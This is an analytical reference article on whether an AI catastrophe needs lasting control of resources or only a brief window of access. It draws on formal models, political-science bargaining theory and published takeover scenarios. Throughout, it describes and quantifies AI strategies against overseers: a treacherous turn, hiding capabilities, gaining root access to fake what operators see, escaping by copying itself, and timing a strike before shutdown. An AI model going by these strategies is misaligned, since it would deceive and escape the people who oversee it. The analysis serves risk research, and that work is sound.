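# Does an AI catastrophe require lasting possession of resources, or only a brief window of borrowed access?

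## Possession, borrowed access and the kinds of catastrophe at issue

Researchers who write about AI catastrophe disagree over what an AI system would have to control to cause one. In some accounts, the system acquires computers, money, factories or territory and keeps them until nobody can stop it. In others, it does decisive harm within hours or days, using accounts and machines that people could have shut off had they reacted in time. If an AI needs years of secure control over resources, people have years to notice and take them back. If a few hours of access are enough, safety depends mostly on what the system can reach in that time and how fast someone can cut it off.

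### An afternoon with a password

*Borrowed access* is the use of a resource, such as an account, a machine or an authority, when someone else can end that use. *Possession* is control of a resource that others cannot in practice take away before the holder has finished the plan. If a wholesale firm lends a clerk the administrator's password for one afternoon, the clerk has borrowed access to the customer records. A competitor who has just bought the firm can get at the same records that afternoon, but she has possession. She can close the firm this week or next spring, and nobody in the office can lock her out.

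The clerk's *access window*, the time between gaining borrowed access and losing it, is four hours at most. Suppose he wants to ruin the firm by erasing all six copies of its customer records, and each copy takes him half an hour to erase. Cutting off his access saves the records only if at least one copy survives, so the *point of no return* is the moment he erases the last one. An action's *completion time* is how long it needs access to reach that point, which here is three hours.

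*Withdrawal time* is the time people need to notice a harmful action, decide to act and cut off access. If an alarm reaches the IT manager after twenty minutes, she spends an hour trying to reach the director, and disabling the account takes another ten minutes, then the withdrawal time is an hour and a half and three copies survive. If the clerk finds a command that erases all six in five minutes, the IT manager will be too late even though she responds just as quickly. The window can also close for reasons unrelated to the harm, such as the administrator coming back early. The clerk may also spend the first hours on quiet preparation that sets off no alarm.

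Even if the clerk erases everything, the firm may survive, because staff can rebuild the list in a month or two by phoning customers and using invoices that suppliers have kept. To make the damage last, the clerk would have to come back and keep erasing, but by then he has no password. *Follow-up* is whatever must still be done after the first attack for its result to last, and the competitor can do hers whenever she likes. The clerk could instead spend his afternoon setting up a second administrator account under an invented name, which would keep working after five o'clock. *Conversion* is using an access window to gain control that outlives it.

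Stopping an AI system and stopping the damage it has started are separate tasks. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measure the persistence of an AI disaster by how hard it is to prevent the AI from taking further harmful actions and how hard it is to interrupt the process it has already set off. They compare this process to a row of falling dominoes, where interruption means halting the fall but not standing the fallen pieces up again. Withdrawing access deals only with the AI's further actions. If an AI system has caused the release of a contagious virus, the virus will still spread even if the operators switch the system off within the hour.

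Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, uses "point of no return" more broadly, to mean the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day may fall years before any AI has firm political control. In one of his examples, a highly capable AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue what its developers intend), and other developers are about to build and release their own. He adds that people may lose influence over the future gradually, over several years, rather than on a single day. The narrower sense concerns one action and one grant of access, and has the advantage that the time needed to complete the action and the time needed to withdraw the access can both be measured, at least in principle. Kokotajlo's sense covers a case the narrower one misses, where people could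 still cut off the access but no longer have any realistic prospect of doing so.

### Catastrophe, takeover and extinction

*Catastrophe* means harm on a vast scale. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, sets the threshold at serious damage to human well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths. *Takeover* is the lasting loss of human control, and *extinction* is the death of all humans.

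AI takeover and mass death can each happen without the other. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt counts an event as takeover only if AIs acting egregiously against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, and not through deals that they largely honour. Given such a takeover, he guesses that about half of the people now alive would die in expectation and that the chance of literal extinction is around 25%. He also notes that failed attempts could kill many people. John Clark Levin, replying in 2026, expects either few deaths or the deaths of nearly everyone, because hospitals, armies and supply chains limit deaths until they fail, after which they protect no one. He puts expected deaths given takeover at about 89%. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort work on a very speculative topic, and neither his estimates nor Levin's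 are firm enough to rely on.

Whether a catastrophe requires lasting possession of resources can depend on which of the three kinds it is. Killing ten million people is a catastrophe even if the AI keeps no resources afterwards. Sotala points out that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without any superhuman intelligence. That authority is borrowed, since other people can remove the person who holds it, but removing them afterwards would not undo the deaths.

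Takeover is lasting by definition, so an AI that takes over must end up possessing some resources. The open question is whether it must already possess them when it moves against people, or whether it can start with borrowed access and gain possession through that move.

An AI that caused human extinction would not need to hold resources afterward, because nobody would be left to take them back. It could even destroy itself in the process. But killing everyone is difficult. An attack that killed nine people in ten would leave roughly 800 million alive, some of them armed and many of them hard to reach. Either the initial process would have to kill everyone unaided, or somebody would have to carry out a long follow-up. In Greenblatt's estimate, 15 of the 25 percentage points for extinction come from industrial expansion by AIs that already rule, for instance expansion on a scale that boils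 the oceans. That route depends on lasting possession, while a virus that spread to everyone would not.

Much of the literature instead uses the term *existential catastrophe*, which covers extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Bales (2025) takes two further examples from the philosopher Toby Ord, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. A dictatorship requires the dictator to keep control of the instruments of rule, whereas a collapse can persist with nobody in charge. An argument that existential catastrophe requires lasting possession may therefore hold for dictatorship but not for collapse.

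Regulators favour the phrase "loss of control", but it also leaves the question open, because Stix and colleagues found that the definitions in use differ on whether people can regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which can include a brief lapse. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: deviation, which is relatively easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage but which people can contain at a cost; and strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent. They also plotted twelve concrete scenarios, drawn from a review of 130 works, by severity and persistence. Because they lacked better data, they used the same estimate of economic damage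 for both axes, so the plot cannot distinguish an enormous but brief harm from an enormous and lasting one.

The debate often refers to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead in technology and other respects large enough to allow complete domination of the world. The lead is relative to the opposition, and EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since it may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. Sotala therefore adds a lower threshold, the *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk but may fall well short of world domination.

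### Three patterns

The evidence sorts into three patterns, according to how the AI's hold on resources relates to the harm.

In a *strike finished inside the window*, the harmful action becomes irreversible before anyone ends the AI system's access. For example, a system that controls a river's dams for one night might open every gate before the engineers can reach the controls.

In *conversion of the window into lasting control*, the AI uses temporary access to gain control that remains after the access ends. For example, an AI with a weekend's use of a company's servers could copy itself to machines elsewhere that the company cannot switch off.

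In *slow accumulation of possessions*, the AI gathers resources over months or years and acts, if at all, from a secure position. For example, a trading system invests its profits in data centres and factories until no government is willing to accept the consequences of seizing them.

A single scenario can involve all three. In what Sotala calls the classic takeover, an AI escapes its confinement, secretly acquires influence and resources, and then strikes. In another of his scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", the AIs strike with few resources. Many systems of modest ability move early because each expects a stronger rival to act first if it waits, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. His gradual takeover involves accumulation without theft, as companies, governments and individuals voluntarily hand over one function after another.

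Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" with "accumulative" risk, where "accumulative" refers to a build-up of damage rather than of resources held by an AI. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions caused by AI wear down institutions, markets and social trust until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. This could happen without any AI possessing resources. Her decisive category covers any abrupt event that ends or cripples civilisation, whether an AI strikes using a stolen password or after spending ten years acquiring factories.

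### Possession as a matter of degree

The clerk and the competitor are near opposite extremes, and economists have had to consider the cases in between because legal title and actual control often differ. Geoffrey Hodgson reserves "possession" for control of a resource and "property" for rights that the law sanctions. *Barzel on Property Rights* (Foss, 2007) quotes the economist Yoram Barzel's definition of an economic right, which is based on what people believe they can do with an asset, whatever their legal entitlement. Title still helps, because courts and police will defend an owner. An AI system that owns nothing in law would have to do without that help, or work through a person or company that holds the title on its behalf.

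Using a resource without owning it can also be a source of power. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue that a firm can sometimes motivate people better by controlling who gets access to a critical resource than by allotting ownership of it. Sotala describes a company that keeps an AI formally confined but uses it as a strategic adviser. Because the AI's advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it, the AI is effectively in control.

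Possession is access that others can't end without significant delay or loss. A provider can close a rented server within minutes of learning about a problem. Freezing a bank account may need a court order, and recovering a machine in an uncooperative country may take months of diplomacy, if it happens at all. Taking back territory that an army holds may require a war. The prospect of loss also protects the AIs in Sotala's gradual takeover scenario, where people know that letting AIs run things is risky but leave them running because they are profitable and much of the economy depends on them.

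In the discussion below the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, two readers of Bostrom's book in effect placed the same resource at very different points on this scale. One worried about an AI that trades shares so well that it gathers trillions of dollars, enough to give its masters dangerous power. The other replied that the world would close the stock markets permanently before it tolerated such dominance by a single actor. The first reader treated the fortune as a possession, while the second treated it as borrowed access to a market that people could shut. Their dispute is about withdrawal time and how much damage people would accept to withdraw access.

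Whether a resource counts as a possession also depends on the plan. A hidden server that investigators would need a week to find is as good as owned for a job that takes an hour, but not for one that takes a year. Likewise, an attacker who needs five minutes, against defenders who need ninety to respond, has a hold as secure as any owner's for those five minutes. On a strict reading, every successful strike would therefore involve possession, however brief. The dispute over AI catastrophe is then about whether the hold has to last for months or years, through resistance by people who know what is happening, or only for as long as it takes them to react.

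### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on that dispute. Theoretical arguments can establish under what conditions lasting possession of resources is worth having, but not how many hours a real attack takes. Published takeover stories show what their writers believe an AI would need at each stage. The writers also choose the dates, so a fast story is weak evidence that a fast takeover is possible.

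Feasibility studies estimate the equipment, labour and time that particular harms would require. For harms that nobody has yet carried out, they come closest to showing how long the harm would take and what follow-up it would need, though the estimates depend on what each study assumes about attackers and defenders. Human precedents are useful because real opponents were trying to take the access away, but they are limited as evidence about AI because soldiers and plotters, unlike software, have hands and work at human speed.

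Laboratory tests measure what existing AI systems can finish in a fixed time, often in simulated environments with no live defender. Incidents outside the laboratory provide data on how long AI agents had access and how long it took to withdraw it. None of these incidents has been a catastrophe, and the public record includes only those that someone noticed and disclosed.

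## Theory: how speed and irreversibility set the value of possession

Lasting possession of resources gives an AI more time to act. The value of that time depends on how long a harmful action takes and how much of the damage people can undo after stopping it. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano formalized both quantities when he described a special case of the alignment problem that he called "low-stakes alignment".

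Christiano considers an AI system that makes a long series of decisions. He defines ρ (rho) as the largest gap in expected value between the best and worst choices at any one decision, assuming every later decision is a good one. The latency, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before its operators can retrain it on what has happened so far. If the system makes the worst possible choice every time until it is retrained, it can do at most ρ multiplied by k in damage.

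Suppose one decision can destroy at most a millionth of everything people value (ρ), and the system makes 1,000 decisions (k) before operators retrain it. Then 0.1% of all value is at risk. Retraining twice as fast halves that amount, while a faster system raises it by making more decisions in the same time. At a million decisions per retraining, everything is at risk. If a single decision can destroy everything, ρk equals the total when k is 1, so even retraining after every decision does not help.

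Christiano calls stakes low when people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. His goal is a system whose total performance over T decisions falls short of an aligned system's by no more than a fixed multiple of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system keeps learning. This guarantee offers little protection when ρk is large, since the system could do irreparable damage before it had learned anything. In a low-stakes world, AI systems cannot quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training, so a brief window of borrowed access is never enough for catastrophe. Christiano assumes low stakes to isolate one part of the alignment problem, and he leaves catastrophes to be handled separately.

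Christiano argues that a catastrophe could still happen even if safeguards spread every large change over thousands of days in tiny pieces. If people could not understand what the AI systems were doing, small losses could go unrecognised and add up to a total loss. Operators cannot start correcting an error until they recognise it, so k includes the time they need to understand what went wrong.

### Completion time against access time

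Many harmful actions take time, and an AI system may lose access before it finishes. The model below estimates how often the system would finish. It is an illustration made for this reference and does not come from a published source.

Suppose people may withdraw the system's access at any moment, and the chance that they do so in the next hour is the same however long the access has already lasted. Call this constant rate λ (lambda), so that access lasts 1/λ on average. Let τ (tau) be the action's completion time, and divide it into n short slices. The system keeps its access through one slice with a probability of about 1 − λτ/n, and through all of them with a probability of (1 − λτ/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

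e^(−λτ).

The exponent is the completion time divided by the average access time, so only their ratio matters. An action that needs a third of the average access time has a 72% chance of succeeding, whether that average is ten minutes or ten years.

The table compares a borrowed account that lasts three days on average with a firmer hold, such as a datacentre in an uncooperative country, that lasts 300 days.

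| Completion time | Success with access lasting 3 days on average | Success with possession lasting 300 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 99.99% |
| 3 days | 37% | 99% |
| 30 days | 0.005% | 90% |
| 1 year | almost 0 | 30% |

For an action that takes an hour, a hold that lasts a hundred times longer adds less than 1.5 percentage points to the chance of success. The difference is greatest for an action that takes about two weeks, which succeeds 95% of the time with the longer hold and about 1% of the time with the shorter one. For very long plans, the advantage shrinks because even the longer hold usually ends before the plan is finished. A five-year plan succeeds about 0.2% of the time with a 300-day hold on the datacentre, so a hold of that length hardly counts as possession for that plan.

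Borrowed access can last longer than three days if nobody notices it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites 2012 research on how long computer intrusions last. Attacks using a zero-day exploit, which uses a software flaw unknown to the defenders, lasted 312 days on average. The Conficker worm infected around 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it. These figures are old and concern human attackers, but they show that an intruder with no legal or physical hold on a machine can keep using it for as long as the owner of the hypothetical datacentre. However, the access may end soon after someone notices it, and someone is likely to notice when the intruder does something conspicuous.

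### Repair and follow-up

The table counts an action as successful once it reaches the point of no return. But people can repair some kinds of damage unless someone stops them. Let r be the share of the harm that people could repair if left alone, and let φ (phi) be the follow-up time, during which the AI system must keep its access to prevent the repair. The share of the harm that lasts is then, on average,

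(1 − r) e^(−λτ) + r e^(−λ(τ+φ)).

To cause irreparable damage, an AI needs access to resources only until the attack is complete. To make repairable damage last, it also needs access for as long as it must prevent repairs. If the attack takes one hour and repairs must then be prevented for 30 days, the irreparable damage requires one hour of access, while the repairable damage requires 30 days and one hour.

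| Share people could repair | Lasting harm, 3-day access | Lasting harm, 300-day possession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 49% | 95% |
| 90% | 9.9% | 91% |

With a completion time of one hour, almost all the value of possession comes from the share of the harm that people could repair. The borrowed account would do nearly as much lasting harm as the datacentre if people could repair none of the harm, and about a ninth as much if they could repair nine tenths of it.

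Axelrod and Iliev describe two cyberattacks that show how much damage repair can undo. The computer worm Stuxnet reached the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and disabled about 1,000 of its 5,000 centrifuges. It avoided detection for 17 months, partly by keeping changes in the centrifuges' speed from showing on the control panel. Even so, Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months, and Axelrod and Iliev put the total delay to its nuclear programme at about six months. In 2012 an attack that they attribute to Iran spread to 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Staff noticed it promptly and cleaned it up within four days. The company's critical systems were unaffected because they were on separate networks.

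For mass killing, r is zero because nobody can bring back the dead. It is high for control over a government, because officials, soldiers and voters would keep trying to restore the old order.

An AI system may also need follow-up time to keep itself running. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI that is fully productive only if people receive enough resources to sustain human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise its output falls to a fraction θ (theta), which measures its independence. An AI with θ = 0.1 that wrecked the human economy would lose 90% of its output. If its goal depended on what it produced afterwards, it would have reason to secure chip factories, power stations and robots to run them before it moved against people. If the attack alone achieved its goal, it would not need any of these.

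### Acting now or waiting

So far the AI system's chance of success has depended on how long its access lasts. But it may also choose when to act. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success if it strikes now and a 20% chance if it waits until it is more capable. If it has a 20% chance of still having access by then, waiting succeeds 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so striking now is slightly better. If it has a 90% chance, waiting succeeds 18% of the time and is much better.

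Waiting breaks even at a 25% chance of keeping access, because 0.25 × 0.2 equals the 5% available now. Under the constant-rate model, access that lasts three days on average has a 25% chance of lasting just over four days. Access that lasts 300 days on average has the same chance of lasting nearly 14 months. An AI system with borrowed access should therefore wait only if its prospects will improve within days, while one with firm possession can wait for more than a year. Besides giving a long action time to finish, possession lets the holder choose when to act.

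Axelrod and Iliev studied the same choice for someone who has found a way into a rival's computer system. They call the chance that the method will still work next year if its owner holds back its *Persistence*, and the chance that it will still work if the owner uses it now its *Stealth*. What is at stake varies from year to year, and the owner sets a threshold T below which the method stays in reserve. The value of the method is

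V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w (P − S)],

where s is the current stakes, G(T) is the average gain in the years when the owner uses the method, P and S are Persistence and Stealth, and w is a discount rate.

In their example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9 and Stealth is half of Persistence. If Persistence is 10%, the best policy is to use the method immediately, whatever the stakes. If Persistence is 100%, the best policy is to wait for stakes of at least 4, which makes the method worth 7.69, compared with 6.36 for using it at every opportunity. Higher Stealth favors earlier use, because an owner who can use the method repeatedly has less reason to save it. With Persistence held at 80%, raising Stealth from 10% to 80% lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1. Someone for whom the stakes never change, such as a terrorist group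 bent on harm, has no reason to wait.

China's hold over rare-earth minerals shows why Persistence and Stealth need separate treatment. In 2010 China controlled 97% of the world's exports of these minerals, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China stopped its exports during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China would have done better to save it for a more serious dispute. China's market position looked like a possession because it would probably have lasted for years if left unused, but other countries began to take it away once China used it.

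*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes what waiting might look like from the outside. In what he calls the *treacherous turn*, an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and increasingly so as it becomes more capable, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Developers who test it along the way see it apparently getting safer as it gets smarter, so they give it more access. Good behaviour therefore helps keep the retention chance high. An AI need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy and which at first does so by being helpful. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it.

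*Scheming AIs* (2023) develops the same idea for AI systems in training. The schemer it describes typically performs well while waiting for a chance to escape and seize power. One way to deal with such a schemer is to deny it that chance while continuing to benefit from its work. Developers who manage this prevent conversion, but the schemer still has whatever borrowed access its work requires, so it could still carry out a strike short enough to fit within a single task.

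The choice between 5% and 4% leaves out what an AI system would gain by never striking, which Saklakov (2026) includes in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In his model, an AI earns one unit of reward per time step, and people shut it down with a fixed probability p at each step. Its chance of surviving t steps is (1 − p)^t, the step-by-step counterpart of e^(−λτ). A patient AI that values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's, and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step, can expect about 50 units if it cooperates. If it takes over, it can expect 99 units minus what it loses in the fight. Saklakov concludes that it will fight whenever that loss is below about 49 units. He also finds that an AI with reason to fight should do so immediately, because waiting only gives people more chances to shut it down.

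Saklakov assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, then even when fighting carries no penalty of its own, an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success exceeds about 51% (50.25 divided by 99). At 5%, the AI would do far better to cooperate, unless people are about to shut it down. With a 50% risk of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about two units, while a 5% chance at 99 units is worth nearly five. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if the AI's chances improved over time, which is the condition that makes a treacherous turn worthwhile.

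People can change this calculation by making cooperation worth more. *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. The proposal covers AIs that conspire against their developers but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over, and so may have no other good options. AIs strong enough to take over would probably refuse. The weaker ones' decision would depend on whether they expected people to pay.

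### Shifting power

The same problem of trust arises between states, and political scientists have used it to explain some wars. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so a peaceful division would usually leave both better off. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why states may fight anyway, even when each knows exactly how strong the other is. A weak state that expects to become stronger can offer generous terms today, but it cannot bind itself to keep them once it has the power to demand more. Its rival foresees this and may start a *preventive war*, attacking while it still has the advantage.

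Powell gives the condition under which peace breaks down. Let d be the share of the disputed value that war destroys, and let Δ (delta) be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what it gains by fighting before the shift in power, and the right side is what fighting destroys. If fighting would destroy 10% of the value, a shift of more than about 11 percentage points is enough to cause war. If it would destroy 30%, the shift has to exceed about 43 points.

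An AI system that expects to lose its access is like the declining state. If its developers plan to retrain or replace it, their promises about how they will treat it afterwards depend on their goodwill once it can no longer resist. If it expects to keep its access and grow more capable, people are the declining side. Mohseni models this with two periods, and people can halt the transition to more capable and independent AI after the first. They will halt it if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one, even if some later division would have been better for both sides. A binding promise from the AI would avoid this loss, but the AI may later be able to outthink whoever enforces the promise.

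*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that both sides might then have reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage alone can have this effect. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, and being attacked first lowers it by f. A side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to attack first, and so shifts power against itself. If both sides are patient and fighting would destroy a fraction d of the value, no peaceful division is stable when 2f(1 − d) > d. When d is 10%, an advantage of about 6 percentage points is enough. An AI that could finish its attack before anyone reacted would have a far larger advantage, and so would people who could switch it off without warning.

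Gradual change has a different effect. Powell describes a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which territory is a source of military strength, so each concession makes the other side stronger and leads to further demands. In this model, the state that is losing ground never fights as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, because the rising state always asks for just enough to leave its rival indifferent between conceding and fighting. War breaks out only when one concession causes a jump in power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fixed share of the value, the jump has to be fairly large.

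Fearon's model suggests that people might not resist an AI that accumulates resources slowly. Each additional server or contract might be too small to justify a confrontation, so people could weigh every step correctly and still concede all of them. An AI that needed one decisive resource, such as control of a country's weapons, would be more likely to provoke resistance when it tried to get it. People in Fearon's model concede even though they fully understand what is happening, whereas Christiano's example of slow deterioration depends on people failing to understand it.

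Powell also argues that a state that must pay for deterrence indefinitely may prefer a single war that removes the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying permanently ready for a Soviet attack might drive the United States to war or into a form of dictatorship. If people could keep an AI system's access revocable only through constant, expensive monitoring, they would face a similar choice between paying for it indefinitely and shutting the system down.

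Other political scientists doubt that shifts in power cause war so readily. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, which summarises work with Alexandre Debs, argues that large and rapid shifts driven by outside economic growth are rare, and that most result from a state's own military investments. If rivals can see those investments clearly, peace prevails, because a state does not begin a build-up that it knows would provoke an attack. Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011) shows that shifts in power never cause war between fully informed states that can negotiate over the sources of their power, for example by creating demilitarised zones.

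Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that both remedies would be harder to apply to AI, because its capabilities may increase suddenly and are difficult to measure. It recommends better measurement and limits on capability improvements. Mohseni finds an obstacle to measurement. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI of any alignment benefits from appearing weaker, as long as it expects to lose less by hiding than it would gain by continuing. Concealment would then not prove bad intentions. People also could not tell from the tests when to act, so they might keep extending the access of an AI they would have stopped had they known its abilities. This result depends on capable AIs being fairly rare and on people acting on capability alone. Mohseni therefore advises against a rule based only on capability.

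### Where the models fall short

The model assumes a constant rate of withdrawal for simplicity, but real access often ends differently. If a password expires after exactly three days, a two-day action is certain to succeed and a four-day action is certain to fail, whereas the model gives them success rates of 51% and 26%. An average can also hide wide variation between accounts. Suppose access to one account in ten lasts 30 days on average, and operators close the rest almost immediately. The average is still three days, but a 30-day action now succeeds 3.7% of the time instead of 0.005%, and a one-hour action succeeds only about 10% of the time instead of 98.6%. Nearly all the risk from slow actions comes from the few forgotten accounts, and operators who measured only their average response time would miss this.

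The attack itself can also alert defenders. Suppose an AI system prepares quietly for 30 days, using access that would last 300 days on average while nobody is looking for it. It has a 90% chance of keeping that access through the preparation. It then begins an attack that takes an hour, and the defenders, now alerted, need three hours on average to cut it off. It finishes the attack 72% of the time, so its overall chance of success is 65%. If the attack took ten minutes instead, the overall chance would be 86%. Stealth during preparation and speed during the attack can therefore partly replace access that would survive open resistance. The attack may also make defenders less likely to cut off the AI's access, as in Buck Shlegeris's story of an AI that gains control of the datacentre it runs on and can then interfere with the systems meant to stop it.

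Some preparation needs no access to the target. Burglars can study a building's plans at home, and only the minutes they spend inside count towards the completion time. An AI system differs slightly, because even its planning runs on a computer that somebody else controls. But people have no reason to withdraw access if the planning looks like ordinary work, and the system could also use plans that people or earlier AI systems have left behind. An operation that takes a year from start to finish may therefore need only an hour of the kind of access that defenders watch.

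Whether an AI does better to act now or wait depends heavily on whether a failed attempt would warn people. In the earlier example, an AI with a 90% chance of keeping its access did better to wait for an 18% overall chance of success than to take a 5% chance now. This assumed it could try only once. If a failed attempt went unnoticed, the AI could try now and again later, for a combined chance of 22%. Trying early is better if a failure has more than about a 76% chance of leaving the later opportunity intact. The treacherous turn is therefore a sensible strategy only where people notice failed attempts and respond to them. Where they do not, many early, clumsy attempts are more likely than a long period of good behaviour.

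Borrowed access also becomes much more dangerous when many copies of a system have it and nobody connects one copy's failure with the rest. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure led people to shut down every copy, the chance would stay at 5%.

Saklakov's AI and Powell's states care how long they survive because they strike in order to enjoy something afterwards, but some agents might not care about their own survival. Bostrom points out that an AI might be indifferent to its own shutdown if it expects its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way so that the developers trust its successor more. Such an AI would lose little by losing access, and later systems could do the follow-up. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers*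 doubts that successors would cooperate reliably, since the developers' failure to align one AI gives that AI little reason to think it could align the next. An AI that cares about its own continuation would gain nothing from a successor in any case.

An agent may also take risks because its access is about to end, whatever it wants to happen afterwards. Some AI agents did so in 2026 as their budgets ran low. An AI that values only what it can achieve before it loses access has no use for resources after that. If it can finish a harmful action in the time it has left, the threat of shutdown gives it no reason to hold back.

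## Takeover stories: what the AI holds at each stage, and for how long

In the best-known takeover stories, the AI wants to use the world afterwards, so it always ends up with resources that nobody can take back. The stories differ in what it holds before then. Five published between 2014 and 2025 range from an attack launched over an internet connection to a handover of authority that takes years. Readers can compare them by what the AI holds at each stage, who could withdraw it, how long the stage lasts and when withdrawal stops helping.

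### Skill in place of possessions

*Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's takeover story, which has four phases. Researchers first build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement and rapidly grows more capable. During *covert preparation* it makes a long-term plan, escapes human control if necessary, and pretends to be friendly, as an AI would before a treacherous turn. In *overt implementation* it carries out the plan, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

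At the start of the covert phase, this AI may have nothing but great skill and the computers its developers run it on. Bostrom lists six "superpowers": strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. A skill counts as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. An AI that good at hacking could steal whatever hardware it needed, and could do so late. Its developers could switch it off at any time before it escaped, but its good behaviour gives them no reason to. The summary gives no length for either phase.

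Skill matters so much in this story because people would oppose the AI. Bostrom thinks an agent with no opponents, if it were patient and careful about its own survival, could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with abilities no greater than humanity's, since nobody would ever take anything away from it.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares people facing a superintelligent machine to mice facing people, and Davis asks whether people might be more like mice facing an elephant. A reader in the same discussion pointed out that people 20,000 years ago had few of our capabilities, because most of them come from accumulated knowledge and technology. An AI would start with much of the knowledge but none of the mines or factories. If Davis is right, it would have to acquire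 those slowly, while people could still notice and object.

In the fastest of the five stories, the AI gathers almost no resources. *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a sufficiently intelligent system with a reasonable channel to the outside world could soon stop depending on human infrastructure. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI gets online, buys services from commercial laboratories and pays or persuades an unsuspecting person to do a little of the work by hand. The result is microscopic machinery that copies itself, spreads unseen around the world and kills everyone at the same moment.

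Until the machinery exists, the AI has an internet connection, some money and one person's help. Its developers could cut the connection, a laboratory could refuse the order, and the helper could quit. Once the machinery is copying itself unnoticed, none of these would help, and even deleting the AI would not stop the deaths. The AI would not need to act against survivors, because there would be none, and it would not need human industry, because its machines could do that work.

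The story therefore depends on the AI's ability to invent the technology. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how anyone could know that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts their shapes. However, predicting a protein's shape is a much narrower task than designing a working factory. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that nobody would get a thousand failed attempts at destroying the world's AI chips, because people would notice. An AI whose first few devices failed in a laboratory could face the same problem. Yudkowsky offers the story as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so an objection to this technology would not change his mind about the outcome, and no test of the technology could settle the argument.

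In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky also questions how much people gain by withdrawing access from one system. He expects that two years after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well. Developers who shut down a dangerous system in time would still have to deal with the next one.

### Taking control without inventing anything

In *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter* (2022), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a weaker AI that is powerful and useful but still needs people's intellectual help. It works on the software of the datacentre where it runs, and plants a hidden flaw that gives it *root access*, meaning complete administrative control of every machine. It can then tamper with what people see when they log in and with the commands they give. For about a month, human researchers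 keep improving the AI without realising that some of what they see is fake. The AI needs that month to become strong enough to act openly, defend its datacentres and build factories. Shlegeris thinks that if people die, they probably die at this stage.

The owners could cut the power on any day of that month if they knew the AI controlled the datacentre. Deceiving them extends the withdrawal time, and the AI can use the borrowed datacentre as if it owned it for as long as the deception lasts. Under the constant-rate model, hidden control would have to last 43 days on average to give the AI an even chance of keeping control for 30 days.

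Shlegeris's central claim is that the catastrophic action is relatively easy and entirely zero-sum. Like stealing a computer, it changes who controls something valuable without creating anything. The machines, staff and research programme are already in place, so an AI that takes over a datacentre's software does not have to invent anything or defeat anyone. It only has to remove people's ability to see what it is doing and stop it. It can then gain power through many small steps.

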